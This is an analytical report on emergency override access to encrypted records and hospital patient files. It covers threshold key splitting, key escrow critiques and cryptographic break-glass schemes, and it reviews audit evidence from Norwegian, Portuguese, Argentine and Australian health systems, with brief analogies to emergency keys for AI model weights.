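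The choice of k trades one danger against another. Suppose each of five holders is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.9, and an attacker has corrupted each with probability 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative. If the holders are independent of each other, the chance that at least k of the n are in a given state, when each is in it with probability p, is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

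where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. For three of five, the chance that enough holders are reachable is 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 = 0.9914. The same formula with p = 0.05 gives the chance that an attacker controls enough of them to use the key.

| Arrangement | Key usable in an emergency | Attacker can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
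| Any 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring any three of five key holders is far better than relying on a single holder, both for keeping the key available and for protecting it from theft. If all five people had complete copies, the key would almost always be available, but an attacker would need only one copy. Requiring all five holders would make theft extremely unlikely, but the key would be unavailable in about four emergencies out of ten.

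The IACR, a professional association of cryptographers, ran into this last problem in 2025. It had divided the key to an online election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association could hold its election again, but a doctor who can't open a record in an emergency has no second chance. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) adds that the association would switch to a scheme in which two of the three trustees suffice. With the probabilities used above, that change would raise availability from 72.9% to 97.2%, but it would also raise the chance of capture from about 0.01% to 0.7%, since two trustees could then collude.

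Availability also depends on the deadline. A holder who answers nine in ten calls within a day may answer only half within ten minutes at night. With p = 0.5, a three-of-five scheme is usable exactly half the time, so it is no more available than a single holder. A hospital could pay the holders to be on call, but that would turn an occasional duty into a staffed service.

The assumption of independence is even more fragile. Suppose all five holders work for the same company. An attacker still has a 5% chance of controlling each holder, but two of those five percentage points now come from a single event, an improper order from the employer that all five obey. The chance of capture rises from 0.12% to about 2.0%, roughly 17 times as high. If such orders accounted for all five points, the chance would be 5%, the same as with a single holder. A state needs influence over only three holders,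 so if three live under its laws, a single secret court order or campaign of threats might be enough.

Shared equipment similarly reduces availability. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, and four of those ten percentage points come from failures of a login service they all use, the key is usable 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% if their absences were independent. To be independent, the holders would need different employers, countries and software, which would also make them slower to assemble.

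### The case against key escrow

Governments have proposed trusted parties of this kind before, to give police access to encrypted communications. In 1993, the United States introduced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a master key that the government would keep in escrow. Under later proposals, private companies would hold the keys and release them in response to a warrant. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), written by eleven cryptographers and security engineers, sets out the technical case against all of these proposals.

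Their central point is that escrow requires a key that is both highly sensitive and highly available. People usually protect a very valuable key by locking it away and rarely using it, but an escrow agent has to keep it ready day and night. American rules at the time required an answer within two hours. In that time, the agent had to identify the officer, authenticate the court order, check the dates it covered, recover the right key, send it securely and keep a log. The agent might have no time to investigate anything that looked doubtful.

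Abelson and colleagues also warned that insiders could sell keys or give in to blackmail, and that thieves would find thousands of people's keys in one place. Splitting keys would reduce these risks, but they estimated that even splitting each key in half would at least double the agents' costs. Attackers could also target the system that reassembled the parts, or the reassembled key. They argued that escrow makes already difficult software even harder. Researchers had found several flaws in the Clipper system, which the National Security Agency had designed.

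Pressure from industry and some American allies led the government to abandon the effort by 2000. When police and political leaders revived the idea, many of the same experts replied in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), arguing that the danger had grown. Communications companies had been adopting forward secrecy, which means deleting each key immediately after use so that a later theft doesn't expose earlier messages, whereas escrow requires someone to keep the ability to decrypt. They also argued that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or store them offline, as engineers would normally do with such valuable keys. And they asked who would hold the keys to a message between the United States and China, and whether one government could open it without the other's agreement.

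Their most striking evidence comes from Greece, where unknown people wiretapped 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The wiretappers used an interface that a telephone switch provided for lawful surveillance. The case shows that intruders will use access built for the authorities, but not how often a well-run key holder would fail. The interface was not an escrow system, and no country had run key escrow on the proposed scale, so Abelson and colleagues rely mainly on engineering judgement for that question.

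The argument applies only partly to medicine. The police wanted access without the owner's knowledge, and Abelson and colleagues regarded the owner's vigilance as the first protection against misuse. They were much less worried about a company recovering its own stored files, because a few people who know each other handle the request and nobody needs to hide it. Emergency access to medical records doesn't need to be hidden either, since the key holder can notify the patient the same day. Forward secrecy also matters less, because the patient wants her old records to stay readable. But the doctor needs an answer within minutes, so the conflict between guarding the key and keeping it available is greater than it was for the police.

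Much of the objection about scale would not apply to an emergency key for an AI developer's model weights. A national escrow system would have served millions of users and thousands of police agencies, whereas one developer might have a handful of models and very few emergencies. The objection that keys are valuable targets would still apply in full, because a single key might open the whole model.

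### Making every use visible

A thief who copies an escrowed key can decrypt files on a private computer without anyone noticing. Threshold schemes, which split the key among a group, do not solve this because the owner has no way to find out if the group decides to decrypt, as Scafuro (2019) points out in *Break-glass Encryption*.

Scafuro designed a form of encryption in which nobody can break a file's encryption secretly. It was meant for people who have lost the key to their own cloud files. The cloud company can break the encryption on each file at most once, and if it does so without permission, the owner can detect the violation and prove it to others. To ask for permission, the company sends an alert to an address that the owner registered earlier, then waits for a set time. An owner who still has her secrets can refuse, but if she doesn't answer, the company has permission.

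The company keeps a tamper-resistant hardware token that contains the owner's key. When the company has the token break a file, the token encrypts the contents for the person who requested access, so in a legitimate case the company learns nothing. The token also produces a new version of the stored file marked as broken. A dishonest company might discard the marked version and return the old one. To guard against this, the token re-encrypts every stored file with the current time at fixed intervals, so an owner who receives a file with an old time knows that something is wrong.

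This would fit an emergency department poorly. An unconscious patient can't refuse, so the rule about silence would let the doctor in, but only after the waiting period. She might die during a wait of a day, and five minutes of silence would mean very little, since a patient might just be asleep. The hospital could instead break the record's encryption without waiting or getting permission and justify itself afterwards, which is close to ordinary break-glass access. The patient would find out the next time she opened a file, but breaking the encryption would also let the cloud company read the record.

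Scafuro calls the construction "admittedly impractical", because the token has to keep refreshing every file. The construction also deters only companies with a reputation to lose. The limit of one break per file is useful for someone with thousands of documents, but it would do little to protect model weights, since one break could release the entire model.

In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer accept that ordinary escrow has three weaknesses: the store of keys is a target, its misuse may leave no trace, and human operators can misbehave. They aim for a system in which abuse remains possible but is detected quickly, so that the operators can replace the keys.

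In their design, the police ask a judge for a warrant, w. Before they can use it, they must activate it by publishing two things on a public ledger. One is a proof that the warrant complies with a general policy, which might limit the number of targets. The other is some information about the warrant, though not necessarily the target's name. A scope function, θ, then determines which messages the warrant covers. If a message m has descriptive data meta, such as its sender and recipient, the police can compute

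f(w, (m, meta)) = m if θ(w, meta) = 1, and nothing about m otherwise.

Green and colleagues' scheme needs no master key for messages sent after activation. The sender's device reads the latest entries on the ledger and attaches a second encrypted copy to each message. The police can open that copy only if an active warrant covers the message.

Access to older messages is much harder, because the sender encrypted them before anyone knew there would be a warrant. Green and colleagues need extractable witness encryption, which locks a message with a statement, such as "a judge has approved a warrant covering this message and the police have published it", so that anyone who can prove the statement can open the message. They also show that any system with these guarantees for old messages could be used to build a form of this tool. Cryptographers think a version for arbitrary statements is unlikely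 to exist, although versions for some particular statements do. Green and colleagues conclude that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, by Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues, also proposes access under published conditions, and it too relies on witness encryption and a blockchain.

An emergency medical record is in the harder category because the patient uploaded it long before her accident. Model weights that a developer encrypted before an emergency are too. Green and colleagues say they are not proposing either of their systems for deployment, so the options available now for stored files still depend on trusting somebody.

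A hospital could reduce how much it has to trust any one party. Umbral can split a re-encryption key among several proxies, and Rodrigues and colleagues, who used only one, suggest adding more. Suppose five independent organisations each ran a proxy, and any three could convert a capsule. If each refused to help until the request appeared on a public log, the government entity could open a file secretly only if three of the five broke that rule. No proxy could read the file, and nobody would have to reassemble the complete re-encryption key in an emergency. The resource server would have to delete its copy of the key after splitting it, and patients would have to trust that it had done so.

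## How often do clinicians override access rules, and for what reasons?

Hospitals log the overrides that staff authorise for themselves, and several researchers have counted them. Many of the people who override access rules are secretaries and billing staff, and very few overrides involve an emergency.

### Overriding as routine work in Norway

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system relied on what they call exception mechanisms. They concluded that staff used these mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

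*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control in hospital records, describes two kinds of override in Norwegian systems. In DIPS, the record system that three of Norway's four health regions used, the emergency override is called "blue light", and the user must type a reason. A second override, "green light", covers legitimate everyday work that the access rules fail to allow for, and the user can proceed after picking a reason from a list.

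Staff use the everyday override far more often than the emergency one. Hystad cites figures from Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, which covered eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff there used the everyday override 54,096 times and the emergency one 67 times, a ratio of about 800 to one. Hystad gives these as 17% and 0.07% of all record views, but the two percentages imply very different total numbers of views, so the raw counts are safer to use.

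Hystad also obtained a log from Sørlandet Hospital Trust in southern Norway for August and September 2013. The trust's about 6,600 users overrode the rules 33,577 times in those two months, or about 550 times a day.

| Reason selected | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
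| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Seven other everyday reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 | 0.5% |

Many overrides also came from staff who do not provide emergency care. Over the two months, administrative officers averaged 43 overrides each and secretaries 19.9, while senior doctors averaged 7.6 and doctors in training 7. Multiplying these averages by headcount gives about 11,700 overrides for the 588 secretaries, over a third of the total, and about 5,400 for the 730 doctors in those two grades. Nurses were the largest group of users but were not among the twelve job titles with the highest averages.

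Hystad also used several rounds of questionnaires to have a panel of users rank the problems with access control. Their two main complaints were that the software automatically recognised too few of the situations in which they needed access, and that the list of reasons often didn't include their real one. They also said that they had to override too often, and that it felt like breaking the law while somebody watched.

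### A warning screen in Porto

A before-and-after comparison at the São João Hospital Centre in Porto, Portugal's second-largest hospital, offers evidence on whether a warning changes what people do, which the Norwegian counts do not show. The law allows only a small group to see genetic information, and the hospital's ethics commission and board of directors decided who belonged to it.

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) examines who opened genetic reports there from November 2007 to December 2012. Until April 2009, the software let users outside the authorised group open the reports freely. From May 2009, it showed them a warning first about the override procedure, the law and the possible consequences. They could then withdraw, or select a reason and continue. The table adds monthly averages to the published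 counts.

| | Before the warning (18 months) | After the warning (44 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Views by authorised users | 159 | 567 |
| Views by outsiders | 842 | 3,071 |
| Withdrawals by outsiders | none | 2,537 |
| Outsiders' share of all views | 84% | 84% |
| Authorised users' views per month | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Outsiders' views per month | 46.8 | 69.8 |
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |

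After the change, outsiders made 5,608 attempts and withdrew from 45% of them. Their share of successful views stayed at 84%, and they read more reports each month than before. Ferreira and colleagues nonetheless count the withdrawals as accesses that the single warning screen prevented.

Some of that increase must reflect the growing number of reports. Authorised users never saw the warning, so their views provide a rough baseline. Their monthly views rose by 46%, while the outsiders' views rose by 49%. If the warning had kept out nearly half of the outsiders who would otherwise have read a report, the outsiders' views should have grown much more slowly than the authorised users'. The comparison is crude, since the two groups may have had different reasons to read the new reports, but there is no sign in it that the warning reduced reading by outsiders.

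One possible explanation is that outsiders' interest in the reports grew much faster than the authorised group's, and the warning stopped the extra attempts. Another, which Ferreira and colleagues raise, is that many withdrawals were only first attempts. A user might have closed the window, tried again and then broken the glass, which the log would record as one withdrawal and one override. Users pressed the button marked "I don't want to see this report" in only 171 withdrawals. In the other 2,366, or 93%, they closed the browser. Some may have mistaken the warning for a fault, or hoped that closing the window would leave no trace.

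One of the three people who broke the glass most often fits this explanation well. This user overrode the rule 67 times and withdrew 67 times in 2009 and 2010, then overrode it 64 times and withdrew 61 times in the next two years. Somebody who habitually closed the warning once before overriding the rule would produce numbers like these, but so would somebody who changed their mind half the time. The hospital could find out which by checking how often a withdrawal preceded an override by the same user on the same report within, say, an hour, but Ferreira and colleagues left that analysis for later.

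Even for a final withdrawal, the log doesn't show whether the warning rightly stopped a curious colleague or did harm by deterring a doctor who needed the result to treat a patient. Nobody established which withdrawals were proper.

### The reasons people give

The Porto software let users choose one of two preset reasons or write their own. Users chose urgency for 40% of the 3,071 overrides. For another 27%, they chose the statement that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. They wrote their own reason for the remaining 33%. In 525 of those cases, just over half, the user said they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. Others mentioned studies of thrombophilia (a tendency to form blood clots) or of pregnancy and infertility.

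Urgency is the reason that sounds most like an emergency, but a reviewer can do little with it because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, there are many kinds and degrees of urgency, and the user did not have to say what was urgent. "I requested this test" is much more useful because the hospital can compare it with the record of who ordered the test. Software could make that comparison automatically, before the warning appeared.

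The three users with the most overrides each relied on one reason throughout the four years. One chose urgency for nearly all of their 137 overrides. Another wrote 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. The user with the evenly matched withdrawals gave membership of the authorised group as the reason all 131 times. Someone could have checked that claim against the hospital's list after the first few overrides, and either corrected the list or found that the claim was false.

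A much larger log from Argentina shows what happens when staff constantly have to give reasons for opening records. The Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires had allowed all staff with a login to read every record. In July 2013, it limited who could do so without giving a reason. A patient's family doctor still could, for example, as could a doctor with a recent or scheduled appointment with the patient. Everyone else had to choose a reason from a pop-up window or write one. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) studied the following year's 20.5 million accesses.

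The rules covered 85% of accesses. The other 15% led to about three million requests for a reason, or more than 8,000 a day. Few of these can have come from the emergency department, since its doctors, nurses and pharmacists did not have to give a reason. Staff filled in the box for other reasons about 1.06 million times, and 52% of those entries were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. Among the entries that made sense, the largest groups came from nutrition staff (203,693), referrals (131,946) and billing (124,681).

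In the second half of the year, staff used the free-text box much less. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. They compare this to alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. The yearly intake of new trainee doctors may also have raised free-text use earlier in the year. Any user could select any reason, and nobody checked whether it was true, so the drop in free-text entries did not make the log more reliable.

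Other evidence supports this. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, which found that a third of the heaviest users of overrides did not choose their reason deliberately. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers a different kind of override, in which staff at two Saudi hospitals dismissed drug alerts. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the dismissed alerts, and 68% of the reasons they typed were meaningless characters, such as a single repeated letter.

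Overrides are much harder to review when the recorded reasons are poor. Rostad and Edsberg judged that auditing the Norwegian log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and so many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, simulated the workload at a large hospital with role-based access and found that checking even a few per cent of the overrides would take a great deal of work.

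### Snooping, or rules that are too narrow?

Frequent overrides could mean that staff are snooping, or that the hospital's ordinary rules are too narrow. If it's snooping, staff in every kind of job would presumably look up colleagues, neighbours and celebrities at irregular times. Rules that are too narrow should instead lead staff in the same jobs to make the same overrides day after day.

The logs fit the second pattern much better. Nutrition and billing staff in Buenos Aires needed records for work that the hospital's rules didn't allow for. In Porto, hundreds of overrides apparently came from doctors who wanted the results of tests they had ordered themselves. These examples rely partly on the reasons people gave, and a snooper can also select "patient under my care". The job titles at Sørlandet are stronger evidence, because users don't choose their job title when they override. Administrative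 officers there overrode more than five times as often as senior doctors, and it is much more likely that the rules fitted their work badly than that they were so much more curious.

Research at the University of Michigan supports the innocent explanation for record access in general, though it covered all accesses, not only overrides. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Fabbri and LeFevre, used a week of hospital logs with over four million entries and searched the hospital's other data for a connection between reader and patient, such as an appointment. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), the method could explain over 94% of accesses. However, a connection does not prove that the reader needed everything they opened, and the unexplained 6% would still be about 240,000 accesses.

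Hospitals have seen a similar pattern with locked medicine cabinets, which let nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports frequent non-urgent overrides and links them to poorly suited procedures, confusion about what the rules allowed, and queues.

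Snooping is not necessarily rare, however. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted having read a record at least once without a professional reason. In another survey, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted it. The real shares could be higher, since people may well under-report this. But the surveys asked whether people had ever done it, so they are weak evidence of what proportion of accesses, let alone overrides, are improper.

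Many staff who snoop would not need an override, because their ordinary access already lets them read the record. In the Oslo survey, 51.9% of respondents agreed at least partly that they could see confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. A low override count could therefore mean that staff respect privacy, or that the hospital gives almost everyone ordinary access.

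A trial at Oslo University Hospital shows how hard it is to measure snooping from logs. Software scored 7.3 million record views for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to managers. Hystad asks why the trial found so few when more than one in eight staff surveyed admitted to snooping. One reason may be that the trial tested only eight of the seventeen suspicious patterns its designers had identified. The software would also have given a low score to snooping that looked like ordinary work.

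Narrow rules probably cause most overrides, and the resulting volume probably helps to hide the improper ones. If one in a thousand of the Sørlandet overrides was snooping, a reviewer would have had to find about 34 cases among 33,577, most of which had a plausible everyday reason. The 180 emergency overrides came to only about three a day, so one person could have read them all. If an AI developer's engineers used an emergency route for routine maintenance, the developer would lose the advantage of having few enough overrides to read them all.

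This is a good argument for moving routine work into the ordinary rules, as Alassia and colleagues did when they used the readable reasons to write new rules. Rostad's thesis also recommends fitting access rules to the way care is organised. But a hospital can easily widen access too far. Sørlandet gave staff wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because they found frequent overrides cumbersome. Wider access reduces overrides by letting more people read records without giving a reason. A better rule would open the record for a specific task, such as answering a referral, and close it when the task was done.

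The evidence is also old. The most recent of these override logs ends in June 2014, and hospitals have since replaced or revised much of their software. The proportions may have changed, although people probably still choose whichever option gets them past a pop-up window fastest.

### What the obstacles cost

None of these log studies followed patients to see whether blocked or delayed access harmed them. Hystad cites surveys that come closer to measuring harm. In the one with 395 respondents, 26.5% said a lack of access had prevented them from carrying out tasks. In another, of 206 hospital staff, 37% said work had been postponed, and 25% said they had not examined the patient's record before providing care. The researchers linked these answers to access control in general, and slow logins may explain some of them. Skipping the record is dangerous because a clinician could miss an allergy,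 but the surveys do not show how often patients were injured.

Logs meant to deter snooping can also deter people who have a good reason to read a record. In the larger Norwegian survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log could trace them. This was much lower than the share who admitted snooping. In the Oslo survey, 14.7% agreed at least partly that they had held back in this way, slightly more than the share who admitted snooping.

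The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence that access controls are safe, because override logs omit clinicians who gave up before reaching the warning and don't record what happened to the patient afterwards. A good first step would be to sample the 2,537 Porto withdrawals and check whether the user was treating the patient and whether the missing report would have changed the treatment.

Some American hospitals put a break-glass step on the charts of employees and their immediate families to keep out curious colleagues. The AMA opposes applying the step to all employees' charts. It points out that the HIPAA privacy rule does not require this, and argues that the extra clicks take clinicians' time away from patients. For employees' charts, it would apply the step only when the employee asks for it. It also sees a use for the step when clinicians from outside the health system, such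 as another hospital's emergency department, open sensitive records.

The AMA represents doctors, who have to click through these screens, and it does not estimate how much time they lose. Its concern is still reasonable given the Buenos Aires log, since staff who see a prompt all day soon stop thinking about it. But its proposal protects only employees who know about the option and request it before they fall ill. Employees' records may need more protection than most, because colleagues have more reason to be curious about one another than about strangers.

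The hospital may be able to keep the protection without much of the burden. The AMA describes the step as a barrier for people who are not on the patient's care team. If the hospital kept an accurate list of that team, the clinicians treating an employee would rarely see the prompt, but curious colleagues still would. Much of the remaining nuisance would come from out-of-date lists, which the hospital could correct without removing the protection from everyone who had not asked for it.

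## Does anyone check the overrides afterwards?

National auditors in Australia and Norway have examined what happens after staff override an access rule, and both found serious gaps in the checking. Australia is the better test because the system's operator learns of every override without relying on clinics to report themselves. Whenever somebody uses the emergency function of My Health Record, the national collection of health summaries, the software notifies the Australian Digital Health Agency, the government body that operates the system.

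### What Australian law allows

Section 64 of the My Health Records Act 2012 lets a healthcare provider override a patient's restrictions on two grounds, which the Australian Digital Health Agency explains to clinicians in *My Health Record emergency access function*. The first is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The provider must reasonably believe that the information is necessary to lessen or prevent the threat, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The second is a serious threat to public health or safety. The provider must still reasonably believe that the information is necessary to lessen or prevent the threat, but the consent condition does not apply.

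The case of the unconscious woman in the ambulance easily meets the first ground. Even if her record holds nothing useful, the override is lawful, because the test is what the doctor reasonably believed. A reviewer therefore needs to know what threat the doctor saw and why he couldn't ask her. A log of who opened which record contains neither fact, so somebody has to ask the clinic.

Improper overrides can be quite mundane. In its June 2024 assessment, *My Health Record Emergency Access*, the privacy regulator OAIC reminds clinicians that a patient's forgotten access code does not justify using the function. They also may not use it to look at their own record or a relative's, show a colleague how the software works, or check a job applicant's vaccinations.

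### Notices without answers

The Australian National Audit Office examined the system in 2019, just after it changed from opt-in to opt-out. By then, nine in ten Australians had a record. Monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, or about 0.1% of all uses of the system. Some of that rise was to be expected, since many more people had records.

Only 8.2% of the overrides opened records that patients had protected with advanced access controls, such as a code that providers must enter. If that share held in March 2019, about 17 of the month's 205 overrides bypassed these controls.

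The auditor took the figure as a sign that providers needed more training, which is much more plausible than snooping. The records in the other 92% of cases had no such lock to override, and under the default settings any registered provider involved in the patient's care could already read them. Somebody who wanted to snoop on an unlocked record would gain nothing from the emergency function and would alert the operator by using it.

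Some clinicians may also have used the function just to check for restricted documents. Under the Australian Government's *My Health Records Rules 2026* (2026), a provider generally must not be able to tell from a record that the patient has restricted a document in it. A doctor who finds no medication list might therefore use an override to see whether one is hidden. The OAIC says clinicians may not check for restricted documents in this way unless it is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat.

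Clinicians did, however, override locked records more often than chance would predict. In June 2019, patients had set an access code on only 27,215 records, 0.1% of the total. If clinicians had overridden records regardless of whether they were locked, about one override in a thousand would have met such a code, but about one in twelve met some advanced control. The auditor describes these as the cases in which providers used the function as intended, which is too generous, because a lock shows only that there was something to override and doesn't establish that there was an emergency.

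The operator wrote to the provider about each override to check whether the access was lawful, and kept detailed records of the replies. Some providers never answered, so the operator could not tell in those cases. Some replies pointed to a possible breach of the Act. By the time of the audit, neither the operator nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. The auditor did not publish the number of unanswered letters or possible breaches, so the scale is unknown.

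The law sets a low threshold for such a report. Section 75 of the current Act (Australian Government, 2026) applies as soon as an organisation becomes aware that someone "has, or may have" broken the rules on access. A private clinic must then notify both the operator and the regulator. A state or territory authority need only notify the operator, which must then inform the regulator. The regulator may never hear about a suspicious override at a public hospital if the operator does nothing.

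Section 75 sets a civil penalty for a provider that fails to report a breach, but none for the operator. The section also covers only breaches that involve or may involve the organisation itself, which leaves some room to argue over whether a clinic's misuse involves the operator. The auditor recommended that the operator review its procedures for monitoring overrides and notifying the regulator, and the operator agreed.

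The number of cases can't explain the failure, since 205 overrides a month is about seven a day. The operator's written procedure for monitoring overrides did not cover what staff should do with the replies. The operator also had reasons to avoid confrontation. It needed clinics to join and use the system, and clinicians had told it that security controls could make their work impossible. It told the auditor that its mandate was unclear for a related task, checking whether providers met their security obligations. An organisation that depends on the goodwill of the people it supervises may find it easier to send letters than to follow up on them.

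The operator had agreed to pay the regulator, the OAIC, 3.6 million Australian dollars for work that included at least four privacy assessments between October 2017 and June 2019. The OAIC completed none of them in that period.

### Clinics that did not know

The OAIC later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 retail pharmacies, all of which had used the emergency function at least once in 2022 according to the operator's logs. Of these, 272 answered at least part of the survey. The OAIC already knew how many overrides each one had made, so it could check some of the answers.

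| What the OAIC asked about | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Use of emergency access in 2022 | 145 of 222 (65%) said there had been none |
| Number of overrides in 2022 | 37 of 222 (17%) gave the right number |
| Keeping a record of each override | 28% |
| Reviewing system access logs | under 13% |
| Training staff in emergency access | 109 respondents |
| Finding possible or actual misuse | 16 respondents |
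| Telling the operator about that misuse | 6 of the 16 |
| Telling the regulator about it | 5 of the 16, of which the OAIC could confirm 3 |

The 65% who reported no overrides may have been mistaken rather than lying. The survey ran in 2023, and the person who filled it in may not have been the one who used the function. But they could have answered correctly by checking their clinic's access log. Even among the respondents who said they recorded each override, all but one appeared to have incomplete records.

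Written policies did not help much. Of the 89 respondents whose policies covered what to record after an override, almost half did not keep such records. Among those that reviewed their records, more than half had no schedule for doing so.

The survey is much less informative about how many overrides were improper. More than 63% of respondents selected no reason that fitted section 64, but about half of these had said their organisation did not use the function at all, which indicates ignorance rather than misuse. Another common answer was that the patient had consented. Access with consent can be lawful under other parts of the Act, although the emergency function is the wrong way to get it. Just 14 respondents (5%) gave only unauthorised reasons. The true share could be higher, since clinics that don't know about their overrides can't report improper reasons for them.

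The OAIC chose the sample partly for its high use of the function, so the percentages may not hold for all clinics. It also did not ask for policies, logs or other documents as proof. More importantly, it could not include public hospitals, because they fall outside the federal privacy principles it was assessing. General practices accounted for 846 of the 6,557 overrides in 2022 and pharmacies for 1,597, together 37%. The OAIC gives their combined share as 24%, but that is the pharmacies' share alone. Most overrides therefore happened elsewhere, including in public hospitals, where many of the real emergencies presumably occur.

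Completing the survey prompted some clinics to review their overrides, and they found possible cases of inappropriate access. This is modest evidence that a direct question from a regulator leads to checks that a written policy had not produced.

### What has happened since

At the time of the 2024 assessment, the OAIC was considering further action over other cases of possible unauthorised access. Little public action has followed. OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities* (2024) describes four formal decisions against healthcare providers in the year to June 2024. All four concerned inadequate written policies on security and access, and none concerned an improper override. The investigations had begun the year before. The OAIC ordered three of the providers to correct their policies, and the fourth had already done so.

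A year later, OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities* (2025) lists two new assessments, both of how prepared private hospitals are for a data breach, and no follow-up on emergency access. The OAIC had never gone to court for a civil penalty or an injunction over My Health Record. It received 39 breach notifications in the first of these years and 18 in the second, none of them from the operator.

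That zero could mean that the operator found nothing suspicious in two years of overrides, or that it left the reporting to the clinics. The first seems unlikely, because overrides averaged about 546 a month in 2022 and 16 organisations in the OAIC's survey alone had found possible misuse at some point. But neither annual report gives the number of overrides the operator queried or the answers it received, so nobody outside can tell whether the operator fixed the problem that the auditor found.

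Under the 2026 rules, in force since 1 April, a provider must promptly help the operator with any inquiry, after reasonable notice, as a condition of its registration. It must keep logs of each person's access for five years and hand over copies within seven days of a written request. Its security policy must cover training, user accounts and ways to identify security risks, among other things. The rules do not explicitly require a regular review of emergency overrides, so a clinic could keep the required logs without reading them.

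### Four Norwegian hospital trusts

Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, found similar neglect inside large hospitals. For its 2014 report on access to patient records, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, it tested the record systems in sixteen departments across four hospital trusts. Staff who overrode the access rules had to give a reason, but the software accepted any word or character, even a full stop. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had little basis for checking whether an override had been necessary.

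None of the four trusts systematically checked its logs for improper access on its own initiative, although all had procedures that called for routine checks. The few checks they made were mostly at patients' request. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it did about ten a year. Oslo University Hospital reviewed the logs of prominent patients twice a year, but its staff opened records more than 100 million times a year. Most of the departments did not know how to get the logs, which they had to order from central staff. The auditors thought that whether a trust discovered snooping was almost a matter of chance.

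Emergency access was a partial exception. Two of the four trusts did not use the emergency override. Of the two that did, the Bergen trust said it reviewed the log of emergency access every month, as one would hope. The auditors did not say what those reviews found.

Two other findings cast doubt on the logs. Staff at two trusts had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, in which case the log would show the wrong person. At the North Norway hospital, one employee's everyday override opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours, and they could read it through normal access without giving a reason. A reviewer who looked only at overrides would have seen the first employee's entry and reason, but not the other staff who then read the record.

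### Patients as reviewers

Patients know things that auditors don't. The woman from the ambulance knows which hospitals have treated her, and she may recognise the name of a former husband's sister. St. Olavs Hospital told the Norwegian auditors that the snooping it found had come to light through specific suspicions and tips from patients. This is the most direct evidence in either country that a particular kind of check finds improper access, but that check depends on a source of tips that an AI developer would not have.

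Norwegian law gave patients a right to a printout of their access log. In Australia, patients can see their access history online, but it shows which organisation opened the record, not which employee. A patient who sees an unfamiliar pharmacy on the list can complain. She is less likely to notice if a receptionist at her own clinic opens her record out of curiosity, because she expects to see the clinic's name there.

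Australian patients can also choose to receive a text message or email when somebody uses emergency access on their record. The 2026 rules require the system to offer these notifications but not to send them automatically. The Australian National Audit Office did not report how many people had turned them on. If the share was similar to the 0.1% of records with an access code, almost nobody would have received one. Complaints to the regulator about My Health Record fell from 15 in 2023–24 to three in 2024–25, which could mean that patients had few problems or that few patients were looking for them.

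Automatic messages to patients would be a cheap improvement. At the 2022 rate, the operator would send about 18 a day. Each message could name the clinic, give the stated reason and tell the patient how to object. Patients would need a way to opt out, because even a proper override would alarm some of them, and a few could be in danger if a violent partner read their messages. Patients are also poor judges of legitimate work they don't see, such as billing or a referral. They could usefully raise questions, but somebody else would have to decide whether the override was justified.

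### What software can pick out

All four Norwegian trusts said their existing tools were unsuitable for finding snooping because there were far too many entries to check by hand. They pointed to a project, due to report in March 2015, that would use statistics to pick out unusual access. The earlier Oslo trial gave managers 29 record views to examine, which shows that such software can produce a list short enough to read.

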